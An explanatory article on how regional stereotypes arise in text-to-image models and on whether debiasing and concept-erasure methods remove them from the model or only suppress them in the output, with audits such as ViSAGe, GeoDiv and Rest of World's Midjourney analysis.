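# Regional stereotypes in AI-generated images, and whether debiasing removes them from the model or only hides them

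## How a prompt becomes an image and where a regional stereotype can enter

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt, such as "A photo of an Iranian person". In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) gave this prompt or close variants to three openly available models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. The images repeatedly showed beards, turbans and religious dress, though the prompt mentions none of them. A model's default image is what it produces when the prompt names a place or a people and leaves the rest open. Default images of other countries use other tropes, such as the sombrero for Mexico. Researchers have built many methods, usually called debiasing, that make such tropes rarer. It is harder to tell whether a given method removes the association from the model or only keeps it out of the image, and the answer depends on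 where in the process the trope enters.

### From training data to finished image

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and don't change while the model generates images. The prompt, the random noise from which generation starts, and a few settings can vary from image to image. If turbans keep appearing while the noise changes every time, the cause must be among the things that stay constant: the weights, the words that reach the model, and the settings.

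The model learns its weights from huge collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and those collections cover the world unevenly. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to infer the country from captions about 20 common things, such as houses, cars and kitchens, in three English-language collections. Of the captions that indicated a place, 48.0% were from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from all of Africa and 1.8% from South America. More than half of all the captions indicated no place, so the origin of those images is unknown.

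A country can appear often in training data and still be shown in a narrow range of pictures. In one of the collections, Norway turns up more often than Mexico, but its pictures are less varied, mostly mountains, scenic views and bridges. The model narrows the range further. Basu and colleagues generated 250 images for each pairing of subject and country with Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on data from an earlier release of that collection. Real pictures were on average 2.7 times as diverse as generated ones, though the many close-ups among the generated images may explain part of the gap. Generated Indian cars tended to look old and dilapidated, while the real photographs showed all sorts of cars.

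Whether locals or foreigners took the photographs may also matter. For *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) checked 2,000 geotagged pictures per country from the photo-sharing site Flickr, a common source for image datasets. Foreigners had taken 169% more of the Sierra Leone pictures than locals had, but 31% fewer of the Swiss ones. Naggita and colleagues warn that such collections miss private, daily life and invite stereotyped portrayals. Their content analysis supports this only weakly, since paid annotators found African and European pictures about equally likely to show nature, public places or the outdoors.

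*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) gives an early and clearer example of the link between training data and output. For each of 50 countries, it retrieved the 100 training images closest to the country's name followed by "body". Over 90% of the images for Japan were sexually explicit, against a global average of 22%, and Stable Diffusion mainly produced nudity for prompts containing the word "japanese".

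Once a user types a prompt into a commercial product, a language model may expand, translate or otherwise change it before the image generator receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) calls this step prompt revision. Users typically cannot switch it off, and while programmers can retrieve the rewritten text, people on the web page never see it. The rewriting can add a stereotype to the prompt in plain words. For Mexico, Urman and colleagues found insertions such as "sombrero" and "mariachi". An image generator that faithfully follows its input will then produce the sombrero even if its own weights don't associate Mexico with sombreros.

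The text encoder then turns the prompt into numbers the image generator can use. Many developers take a ready-made encoder, often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and leave it unchanged while they train the rest of the system. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, therefore calls the encoder the first entry point for bias. The encoder's numbers for "Iranian" may be close to those for "turban" before any image exists.

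The best evidence for a cultural effect at this stage comes from *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), which replaced single Latin letters in prompts with near-identical ones from other scripts, such as Cyrillic. This pulls the images towards the cultures that use those scripts. The CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed significant associations for all five groups of characters tested. A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on about a hundred languages, showed none, so the associations depend on how the encoder was trained. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) found that CLIP associates pictures of people who look Arab-Muslim or African-American with unpleasant concepts, and names the encoder as one reason why Stable Diffusion's biases differ from those of its training images. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) argues mathematically that bias in the encoded prompts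 implies bias in the images near them, but its measurements concern gender and occupation. For example, "firefighter" in CLIP has a similarity of 0.971 to its male version and 0.919 to its female one.

Only now does the image itself begin to form. Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, steered by the prompt. During training, developers mix an image x₀ with random noise ε. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

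xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ shrinks as the step number t rises, so less of the image and more of the noise remains. The network learns to predict ε from the noisy image and its caption. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a portion and repeats. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a closely related method called flow matching, and the survey treats the sources of bias as the same for both. The image's broad features appear early. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) reports that even the first prediction contains the layout, the main colours and the placement of objects, and Dehdashtian and colleagues saw beards taking shape within the first few steps.

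The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. For each patch of the unfinished image, a layer scores the relevance of each piece of the encoded prompt, then adds in information from those pieces in proportion to the scores. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q comes from the image patches, K and V come from the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The word "Iranian" can therefore affect the patch where a head is forming. If training has tied the word to cloth wound around a head, cross-attention brings that cloth into the image. Newer models such as FLUX.1 use joint attention layers, which merge text and image, for the same purpose.

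At every step the system also applies guidance, a setting or added term that pushes the denoising towards or away from some content. In the usual form, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the system exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(empty) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

At w = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect. Higher values make images follow the prompt more closely, and the defaults are well above 1, at 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. In the ideal case, the model draws images x for a prompt y with probability proportional to p(x)·p(y | x)ʷ.

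As an invented example, suppose that 1% of a model's images show a turban when the prompt is empty, and 40% when it is "an Iranian person" and w = 1. The prompt raises the odds of a turban from 1:99 to 2:3, a factor of 66. At w = 2 that factor applies twice, which gives odds of 44:1, or about 98% turbans. This calculation treats all turbaned images alike, and real sampling follows the formula only roughly. But an attribute that is much more common with the prompt than without it can take over, even if it appears in only a minority of pictures at w = 1. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* describes how guidance concentrates images around the dominant types and suppresses the rare ones.

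Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured such an effect for gender and occupation, with a smaller test on race and none on regions. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance exaggerated the real-world majority in 96.2% of cases where most workers are men, but in only 39.6% of cases where most are women. They trace the difference to the empty prompt, for which the model leans towards women. Guidance subtracts that prediction and so pushes towards men. They divide bias into model bias, which is the gap between the images and the target at a reference setting, and guidance bias, which is whatever changes when the user moves away from that setting. The number of stereotyped images can therefore rise or fall with the guidance setting even though the model's weights stay the same.

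Last, the product may run safety filters on both the prompt and the finished image. These filters affect which pictures of a country people can get, though they don't add stereotyped details such as turbans. Urman and colleagues resubmitted refused prompts up to five times, but DALL-E 3, an OpenAI system, still returned nothing for 152 of 8,960 prompts. A disproportionate share of these were political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian places.

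### What counts as a regional stereotype

A regional stereotype is an attribute that images show for a place or its people far more often than it occurs there, in line with a common generalisation about them. Dehdashtian and colleagues turn the first half of this definition into a number, the stereotype score:

stereotype score = max(0, P(attribute in the images) − P(attribute in the real population))

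Stable Diffusion 3 put a turban in 69% of its images of Iranians. The real share is 0.2% by the paper's figures, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is 68.8 percentage points. For Indians, the same model showed turbans in 0.9% of images, against a real share of 2%. Because that difference is negative, the score is zero.

Many earlier metrics measured imbalance, and counted a set of images as unbiased if half of them showed an attribute and half didn't. By that standard, a model would have to show half of all Iranians in turbans to be unbiased. The direction of an imbalance also matters, because a model that made nearly all doctors women would be biased without repeating the stereotype that doctors are men.

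The weak point is the second term, the attribute's real share. Censuses record how many people are men or women, but not how many wear sombreros. Where Dehdashtian and colleagues had no statistics, they treated the attribute as a matter of personal choice and set its real share at 50%. Stable Diffusion 3 showed a sombrero in 17.6% of its images of Mexicans and so scored zero, though clearly fewer than half of Mexicans wear sombreros. With a guess of 1%, its score would be 16.6 points, and FLUX.1's would rise from 8.6 to 57.6. It is also unclear which share to use, because the shares of people who own a sombrero, wear one today, and would wear one for a portrait all differ.

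The first term also has problems. To count turbans, Dehdashtian and colleagues used a version of CLIP, which checks whether an image is a closer match for a description with the attribute or one without it. On photographs of celebrities, it was right about 96% of the time for hats and 83% for beards. Many text encoders belong to the same family of networks as CLIP, so CLIP may share their associations.

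The definition also requires a common generalisation. Without it, any odd regularity in the images would count as a stereotype. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) starts from SeeGULL, an existing list of stereotypes about nationalities, and keeps only the attributes a picture can show. It keeps "sombrero", for example, but drops "intelligent", which SeeGULL attaches to Chinese people. Three annotators, all based in the United States, judged the 1,994 attributes, and their judgements left 385. Dehdashtian and colleagues instead asked a language model for at least 15 candidates per nationality. Neither method can measure a stereotype that is missing from its list.

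### Neighbouring harms

Stereotyping is one of the representational harms, which concern how a group is portrayed. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) contrasts these with allocational harms, where people lose access to opportunities or resources. Definitions vary between papers. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) defines stereotyping as relying on oversimplified beliefs about a group, erasing as failing to recognise its people, attributes or artefacts, and demeaning as casting it as lower in status and less deserving of respect.

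Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, collected cases of each from students in Ghana, Nigeria and India. The students were looking for failures, so their examples show what can happen but not how often. One prompt was for a surgeon from the Ewe, an ethnic group in Ghana, performing heart surgery. The image showed a white man operating on a sheep, which erases the surgeon's ethnicity and skill. A prompt for a bride in an Indian marriage returned only North Indian ceremonies, a regional stereotype within one country. Another prompt, for a boy on his way to a high-school physics class in Jharkhand, in eastern India, produced an image of him in poverty, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. Rastogi and colleagues class this image as demeaning.

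Exoticism is harder to define. It presents a place through what outsiders find picturesque or strange, and it can seem complimentary. SeeGULL lists "colorful" as a stereotype of both Indians and Mexicans. Urman and colleagues add the idea of flattening, which means reducing a culture to a narrow set of elements. In their scheme, every stereotype involves flattening, but a portrayal can be flattened without being stereotyped.

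These distinctions matter for debiasing because the stereotype score measures only one of the harms. If a method removes every turban from images of Iranians, the score for turbans falls to zero, but the images no longer show the Iranians who do wear one.

### Where one can intervene

Debiasing methods can also intervene at nearly every stage. A sampling-time intervention changes the prompt, its encoding or the denoising steps without changing the model's weights. A weight-changing intervention changes the weights, either by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or by editing them directly. Kim and colleagues sort earlier debiasing methods in a similar way. Some add guidance, adjust the encoded prompt or manipulate the half-finished image, while others retrain the model or update parts of it, such as the cross-attention layers.

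| Place | What one can change | Alters the image generator's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add, rebalance or recaption images, then train again | Yes |
| Prompt revision | Change the rewriting instructions, or add varied descriptions | No |
| Text encoder | Fine-tune or edit the encoder | Yes |
| Encoded prompt | Shift the numbers for this one prompt | No |
| Denoising network, including cross-attention | Fine-tune the network or edit selected layers | Yes |
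| Denoising steps | Change guidance or the half-finished image | No |
| Final filter | Block an image or generate another | No |

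## What it would mean to remove a stereotype from a model

The worry that debiasing may hide a bias without removing it predates today's image generators. It comes from work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Embeddings pick up social patterns from their training text, and by 2018 researchers had published methods for removing gender bias from them. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two of these methods in *Lipstick on a Pig*. The paper covers only gender bias in word embeddings, but its argument also applies to regional stereotypes in images.

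### Lipstick on a pig

Both methods used the same measure of bias. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction, and a word's bias is its projection onto that direction, w · (he − she). One method set this projection to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". The other trained new vectors that store gender mainly in their last number, which the user can drop. Both methods cut bias drastically by this measure.

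Gonen and Goldberg then looked for gender elsewhere in the vectors. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest bias before debiasing, half leaning male and half female, and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original leaning for 92.5% of the words with the zeroed projections, down from 99.9% before debiasing, and for 85.6% with the retrained vectors, compared with 100% for ordinary ones. Chance would give about 50%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the leaning of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% of them with the zeroed projections and 96.5% with the retrained vectors.

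Debiasing moved words relative to the gender direction but left most distances between them unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Some of this closeness surely reflects ordinary meaning, since nurses and caregivers do similar work, but a program that learns from these vectors, for example to screen job applications, can still pick out the words that lean female. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

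Later doubts about image generators follow the same pattern. A method lowers the bias measure it targets, and critics then find the bias in another way. Suppose a developer makes the prompt "an Iranian person" produce few turbans. If the model's encoding of "Iranian" is still close to those of "cleric" and "shrine", a prompt about an old Iranian man in a garden may still produce a turban.

### Three criteria, from lenient to strict

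The most lenient criterion for removal is that the stereotype does not appear in images generated from a set of test prompts. Counting attributes in images, as the stereotype score does, checks only this. But a short list of test prompts can't cover every prompt a user might write. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025), a study of gender and occupation, found that debiasing that works for "an assistant" can fail once the prompt adds "wearing a pink hat".

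A stricter criterion is that nobody can read the stereotype from the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an image. *LEACE* (2023) works with an exact version of this idea, called linear guardedness. Let X be the activity and Z a yes-or-no label, such as whether the picture shows a turban. A linear classifier predicts Z from a weighted sum of the numbers in X. X linearly guards Z if no linear classifier has a lower expected error than a fixed guess that ignores X, for any convex measure of error. *LEACE* proves that this is the case exactly when the average activity is the same for both labels:

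E[X | Z = yes] = E[X | Z = no]

If the averages match, every weighted sum also has the same average in both groups, so a linear classifier can't use X to tell the groups apart. The paper also derives a formula for the smallest change to X that makes the averages match.

The guarantee covers only linear readers. Suppose one number in X is +1 or −1, equally often, in pictures with a turban, and 0 in pictures without. Both averages are 0, but squaring the number reveals every turban. Image generators contain many non-linear steps, so such a trace could still affect the image.

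Even a linear classifier can still work better for one group than another after erasure. In one test, *LEACE* erased gender from a language model's encodings of short biographies. The gap between women and men in how reliably a classifier recognised their professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the altered encodings, the gap rose to 0.158.

Internal readings can also suggest a stereotype where there is none. *BiasMap* (2025) reports that in Stable Diffusion the attention maps for "nurse" overlap heavily with those for gender words, an overlap that audits of finished images miss. But "nurse" and the gender word refer to the same figure, so some overlap would appear even without a stereotype.

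The strictest criterion is that the stereotype does not return after small changes to the prompt, the settings or the weights. Counting images or examining the model's internal activity cannot establish this, because the criterion concerns what the model could easily produce. A model that meets a stricter criterion does not always meet the more lenient ones, since it might pass a linear test at one layer and still draw turbans.

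### Why zero on a list of prompts is not removal

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, put the gap between the lenient and the strict criterion into a proposition. Suppose that an edited model with weights θ never produces the unwanted images for any prompt c on a limited list:

p_θ(unwanted image | c) = 0 for every c on the list

Suppose also that there is a small change δ to the weights, and some altered prompt c′, for which

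p_θ+δ(unwanted image | c′) > 0

Then, the proposition concludes, the model has not genuinely lost the concept.

Both conditions can hold together because the equation constrains only the prompts on the list. An edit that makes the word "sombrero" behave like the word "cap" would pass every test prompt containing "sombrero", but would not affect the prompt "the hat that mariachi singers wear". The equation also does not constrain how the model behaves if its weights change slightly, as they may with a little further training.

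The conclusion is close to a definition, because it counts a concept as never removed if a small change can bring it back. It therefore depends on what counts as small, and Liu and Zhang give no figure. With enough further training, a model can learn to draw things it has never seen. One of Liu and Zhang's methods for bringing concepts back is DreamBooth, which ties a new word to a subject by training on a few example pictures. Developers built it to teach models unfamiliar subjects, such as a particular person's dog. Liu and Zhang use the term "personalization–erasure paradox" for the fact that tools for customising a model can also restore what someone has erased from it. If DreamBooth restores a concept, the model may have kept it or may have learned it afresh. A fair comparison would give the same pictures and number of training steps to a model that never knew the concept. If the edited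 model began drawing the concept much sooner, the edit had left some trace of it in the model.

The "> 0" is also a problem. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) sketches a proof that extra noise during sampling gives an erased concept a probability above zero if the model retains even a faint trace of it. That probability could be far too small to matter. Zero is also the wrong target for a regional stereotype, since some Iranians do wear turbans. A usable version would have to specify a broad set of prompts, a limit on further training, and how far the attribute's share in the images may differ from its real share. Neither paper deals with regional stereotypes.

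### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

If a user asks an edited model for a dog and gets a coherent picture without one, the picture is only weak evidence that the model has lost its knowledge of dogs. Diffusion models also produce coherent pictures for random strings of letters. Lu and colleagues propose two possible explanations for the missing dog.

Guidance-based avoidance changes how the prompt steers the denoising. The word "dog" no longer steers the model towards a dog, but the model can still form one, and other inputs may still produce it. Destruction-based removal makes dog images themselves improbable. The prompt still steers towards a dog, and the model produces the nearest thing it can draw. Destruction holds up better against attempts to bring the concept back, but it tends to damage other concepts more. Some methods look like destruction under one test and avoidance under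 another. Lu and colleagues studied ten objects and three art styles, and left relationships and abstract ideas to future work.

Their distinction fits regional stereotypes awkwardly. Destroying the model's concept of a sombrero would remove it from every picture, not only those of Mexicans. The stereotype lies in the steering, because the word "Mexican" pushes the model towards a sombrero that the user didn't request. A correction should change that steering, so a debiasing method is open to objection if "Mexican" still leads to unrequested sombreros under another wording, but not merely because the model can still draw them.

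### A concept and an association

Most research on concept erasure, which means editing a generator so that it stops producing chosen content, targets a single thing, such as a church or a painter's style. A stereotype is a link between two things, and people have good reason to want the generator to produce each of them.

Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, come closer to this problem. In their example, kids and wine are each harmless, but the prompt "kids drink wine" produces an image of underage drinking. They define the task as changing the weights so that the model is much less likely to generate images on the unwanted theme but generates all other themes almost as well as before. Their training pushes the model away from its old behaviour on prompts for the combination and keeps it close to that behaviour on prompts for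 each part. Erasing the parts one at a time works poorly by comparison. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tested pairs such as a syringe and white powder, and found that concept erasure helped only locally and could damage harmless images.

A stereotype also differs from a forbidden combination. A model stereotypes Mexican men when it adds sombreros far too often without being asked, but a picture of a Mexican man in a sombrero is fine when someone requests it.

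| What the edit removes | "a sombrero" | "a Mexican man in a sombrero" | "a Mexican man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | No sombrero | No sombrero | No sombrero |
| The combination | Sombrero | The man or the hat, but not both | No sombrero |
| The stereotyped default | Sombrero | Man in a sombrero | A sombrero about as often as in real life |

Erasing the concept also has side effects, which researchers have measured for animals and objects. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested an erasure method called ESD on the concept "cat" in Stable Diffusion. After the edit, a classifier still recognised a British Shorthair, a breed of cat, in 47% of the images for that prompt, down from 90%. The rate for panthers, which the edit was meant to leave intact, fell from 84% to 42%. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found that the damage falls mainly on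 related concepts, and that erasing A may harm B more than erasing B harms A. An edit to remove sombreros could therefore leave images of "a wide straw hat" unchanged but damage images of other Mexican clothing. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) predicts that current techniques will have particular difficulty with abstract and culturally nuanced concepts.

The criterion of unreadable activity runs into a mathematical obstacle too. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study what happens when an eraser such as LEACE hides one label while another label, associated with it, must stay readable. They tested encodings of face photographs and chest X-rays, and did not examine image generators. Here is their central equation with country and headwear as the two labels, where q is the share of pictures that show Iranians:

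covariance of activity with turbans = average covariance within each group + q(1 − q) · (difference in mean activity between the groups) · (difference in turban rates between the groups)

The two groups are Iranians and everyone else. Linear guardedness sets the left side, the total covariance between the activity and turbans, to zero. If turbans are more common in one group and the activity still distinguishes the groups, the between-group covariance in the last term is not zero, so the within-group covariance has to cancel it. Turbans can therefore still be read from the activity among the Iranians, among the others, or in both groups. If an eraser instead removes the signal within each group, the left side cannot be zero, and the country information in the activity still predicts turbans. He et al. prove a similar conflict for erasers that also block non-linear readers.

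Debiasing needs to reduce the difference between how often a model shows Iranians in turbans and how often it shows other people in them, which neither kind of erasure is designed to change. The model still has to distinguish Iranians from other people, and Iranians with turbans from those without, or it could not follow a prompt for an Iranian in a turban. So finding that information about turbans can still be read from inside a model does not show that the stereotype has survived.

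### Correcting the default or breaking the link

One can argue that debiasing should correct a model's default images and go no further. The images cause the harm, and a model that shows Mexicans in the clothes they usually wear harms nobody by also encoding what a sombrero looks like. The association between Mexico and sombreros is also partly accurate. A prompt for a mariachi band in Guadalajara should produce sombreros even if it doesn't mention them, and a model that had lost the association would portray Mexico worse.

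The link also has two directions. Most people in sombreros may be Mexican, but very few Mexicans wear one, so a model can keep "a sombrero suggests Mexico" and lose "Mexico suggests a sombrero". How easy this is depends on which part of the model is edited. CLIP compares two vectors by a similarity that is the same in both directions, so moving them apart weakens the accurate association along with the stereotype. The denoising network doesn't have this symmetry, so an edit there need not weaken both.

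Others would say that the association itself must be removed, because a corrected default covers only the cases that somebody thought to test. They have support from Gonen and Goldberg's argument that later systems can still use whatever remains in the vectors. People also fine-tune image models for new purposes and write prompts much longer than those in any test.

It is hard to say what would count as removing a stereotype from a model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "removal" to mean taking away the influence of particular training data, most simply by training a new model without it. This works on identifiable pieces of data, but it cannot target a pattern learned across many of them. It also doesn't guarantee that the unwanted content will disappear from the model's outputs. One image model trained without the unlicensed copyrighted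 pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw him, because he appeared in people's personal photographs. To remove a stereotype about sombreros, a developer would have to decide whether to delete every picture of one, only those from Mexico, or just enough that sombreros appear as often as they do in real life.

The last option suggests a better target, which is the model's tendency to add the attribute unasked and more often than reality warrants. Removing that tendency takes more than correcting one default image, but it should not mean cutting every association between Mexico and sombreros. The tendency must not return under varied prompts, other settings or modest retraining, and the model must still draw a sombrero on request. Li and colleagues describe the same tension in their work on gender, calling it a fundamental challenge to reduce bias without disrupting essential semantic relationships.

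### Two models with the same test score

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. Two products, A and B, both add the instruction "show ordinary present-day clothing" to every prompt. A makes no other change to the original model, but the developers of B have also fine-tuned its weights. The table gives made-up figures for the share of images with a sombrero.

| Prompt | Assumed real share | A | B |
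|---|---|---|---|
| "a Mexican man", with the instruction | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| "a Mexican man playing guitar at his sister's wedding", with the instruction | 5% | 45% | 8% |
| "a Mexican man", without the instruction | 1% | 60% | 5% |
| "a man wearing a sombrero", with the instruction | 100% | 96% | 95% |

A and B both have a stereotype score of 3 points on the short test prompt, so an audit using only that prompt would rate them equal. On the wedding prompt, A scores 40 points and B still scores 3. Without the instruction, A is just the original model and scores 59 points, while B scores 4. A is a clear case of suppression. B has passed two harder tests and can still draw a sombrero, so it has not lost the concept. We don't yet know whether it has lost the surplus, since stronger guidance or a short round of retraining might bring the sombreros back.

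In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) measured a gap of this kind for gender. They tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose text encoder other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias. On hand-written prompts about occupations, 49% of its images showed men. They then had a language model search for natural-sounding prompts that would produce men without mentioning gender, and the share rose to 76%. That figure reflects prompts selected to expose the bias; when the language model wrote prompts without this steering, the share was 59%. The same kind of search on the original model reached 91%, so the fine-tuning had weakened the bias even on prompts chosen to expose it, but had not eliminated it.

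## Audits of generated images and the judgement of the people portrayed

To show that a method reduces regional stereotypes, researchers first have to measure how stereotyped the images are without it. Some count what appears in the images, while others ask people from the places portrayed to judge the images. Both kinds of study find a problem, but they often differ on what it is.

### Counting stereotypes for 135 nationalities

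For *ViSAGe*, Jha and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 135 nationalities. That model dates from 2022, so the results are out of date, but the study's design is still worth close attention.

The team included an attribute in its list of 385 visual stereotypes only if all three annotators agreed that a picture could show it. The list includes objects, such as a sombrero, and qualities that a viewer has to infer, such as "poor" or "fashionable". Australians have 63 attributes on the list, Mexicans 46 and Indians 34, while about 30 nationalities, including Omanis and the Swiss, have just one.

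For each nationality, the team generated 15 images, five from each of three plain prompts such as "a photo of a Mexican person". Annotators then saw each image next to the stereotyped attributes for that nationality, mixed with an equal number of random visual attributes. They did not know which nationality the prompt had named. They ticked the attributes they saw and drew a box around the evidence. Three people judged each of the 40,057 pairings of image and attribute.

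The likelihood of an attribute is the number of times annotators ticked it, divided by the number of times they could have. For "poor" and Bangladeshis it was 0.5. Jha and colleagues then computed a ratio for each nationality:

stereotypical tendency = average likelihood of the stereotyped attributes ÷ average likelihood of the random attributes

The ratio averaged about 3. It was 27 for Nigerians, and it had no finite value for a few groups, such as the Togolese and the Danes, because annotators never ticked a random attribute for them. With only 15 images per nationality, a few extra ticks can greatly change a country's ratio, so the ranking of countries is unreliable.

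The random attributes are a sensible control, because an annotator who ticks attributes too readily raises both halves of the ratio. But the ratio doesn't account for how common each attribute is in real life. SeeGULL lists "dark" as a stereotype of Sudanese people, so an accurate portrait of someone from Sudan will often count as stereotypical. The stereotype score would largely correct for such cases by subtracting the attribute's real-life share. The factor of three therefore mixes accurate description with stereotype in a proportion that is hard to determine.

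The team also weighted the attributes by how offensive SeeGULL's raters had found them. Depictions of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia scored as more offensive overall, but Albanians were also among the five groups with the most offensive depictions, and Nepalese people were among the five with the least offensive.

### The pull towards the stereotype

The second half of *ViSAGe* asks where the default image lies between a stereotyped picture and a different one. For each nationality, the team made images from a neutral prompt ("a Bangladeshi person"), from prompts with a stereotyped attribute ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and from prompts with an attribute outside the stereotype ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). CLIP turned every image into a vector, and the team averaged the cosine similarity S between the sets. They speak of a stereotypical pull when

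S(default, stereotyped) > S(default, non-stereotyped)

This held for 121 of the 135 nationalities. By itself, the result shows the direction of the pull but not its strength.

Jha and colleagues attribute such stereotypes to web-scale training data, though they did not test this. The mechanisms from the first section would produce the same pattern. If captions containing "Bangladeshi" mostly accompany pictures of poverty, adding "poor" to the prompt changes the images little, because the model already depicts poverty without it.

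More surprisingly, adding "rich" also changed little. For nationalities from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the stereotyped and non-stereotyped images were very similar. Rich and poor Bangladeshis looked much alike, and both looked like the default, whereas rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different from each other. Skinny and overweight Australians were also easy to tell apart, while Ethiopians looked similar whether the prompt called them skinny or rich.

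If this is right, users of that model could not remove the stereotype by changing the prompt, and adding words to the prompt as a remedy would have had the least effect where it was most needed. There is some reason for caution, because CLIP may place all pictures of Bangladeshis close together based on faces or background, even when the clothes differ. The attributes also vary between countries, and "skinny" and "rich" are not opposites. The sample pictures in the paper support the team's reading, but no human annotators scored this half of the study.

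### Sombreros, slums and beautiful towns

In October 2023 the news site Rest of World published an analysis of 3,000 images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. It covered five subjects, such as "a person" and "a house", in six countries, with 100 images of each subject for each country. A sombrero or similar hat appeared in 99 of the images for "a Mexican person". For "an Indian person", 99 images seemed to show a man, nearly always over 60, and 92 showed someone in a turban or similar headwear. All 100 images of "an American person" included a US flag, while the images of people of other nationalities included no flags. Most of the Nigerian houses looked run-down.

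Nobody knows how many Mexicans wear sombreros, but at such extremes it hardly matters. Even if 50% did, the stereotype score would be 49 points. However, Midjourney may have been an unusually bad case in 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others, but all fail* noted that several widely reported examples from that year came from Midjourney, and that other tools were seriously trying to diversify their images but had not found an effective remedy. Newer models differ widely. In tests by Dehdashtian and colleagues, sombreros were more than three times as common in FLUX.1's images of Mexicans as in Stable Diffusion 3's.

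Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, started from attributes instead of places. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 descriptions that named no place, generated over 50 images per topic, and had people label where the scenes appeared to be. With positive descriptions, such as "a beautiful town", 99% of the images from both models looked Western. With negative ones, such as "slum" or "underdeveloped area", Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 37% African scenes, 33% Western, 8% Asian, and most of the rest Middle Eastern. FLUX.1 showed a similar trend.

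Porikli and Porikli had no real-world figures for where beautiful towns are, so they ran the same prompts through Google's image search. Of the positive places it returned, 62% were Western, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern. This is a much wider spread than the models produced, but none of the places were African, so the search engine is a poor standard of fairness. The study matters for debiasing because it prompts for a kind of place and checks which region the images show, rather than naming the region in the prompt. A developer could correct every image of "a house in Nigeria" without changing what the model draws for "a slum".

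### Newer models make richer pictures with less variety

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits and covers more recent systems. It used 160,000 images generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5 and FLUX.1. Each prompt named one of 10 everyday things, such as a car, a house or a stove, in one of 16 countries, and each model made 250 images per pairing. There were too many images to label by hand, so a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions about each one. It also rated how affluent the scene looked and how well maintained the object was, from 1 to 5.

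Across the models, images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average affluence score of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Dirt or gravel roads appeared in the background of 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria, while paved roads appeared in 85% of those in the United States. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed 99% of Egyptian houses as stone and 88% of British houses as brick.

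To measure variety, Basu and colleagues took the entropy H of the answers to each question and rescaled it by the number of possible answers, k:

diversity = (exp(H) − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

Suppose a question about walls has four possible answers. If every house is brick, H and the diversity are both 0. If the houses split evenly between brick and stone, exp(H) is 2 and the diversity is one third. The diversity reaches 1 only if all four materials are equally common. The formula therefore measures evenness rather than realism, and accurate images of a country where most houses are brick should score low. For this reason, *GeoDiv* also compares the generated images with GeoDE, a collection of photographs taken by people around the world. The real objects had an average diversity of 0.60 and the generated ones 0.44.

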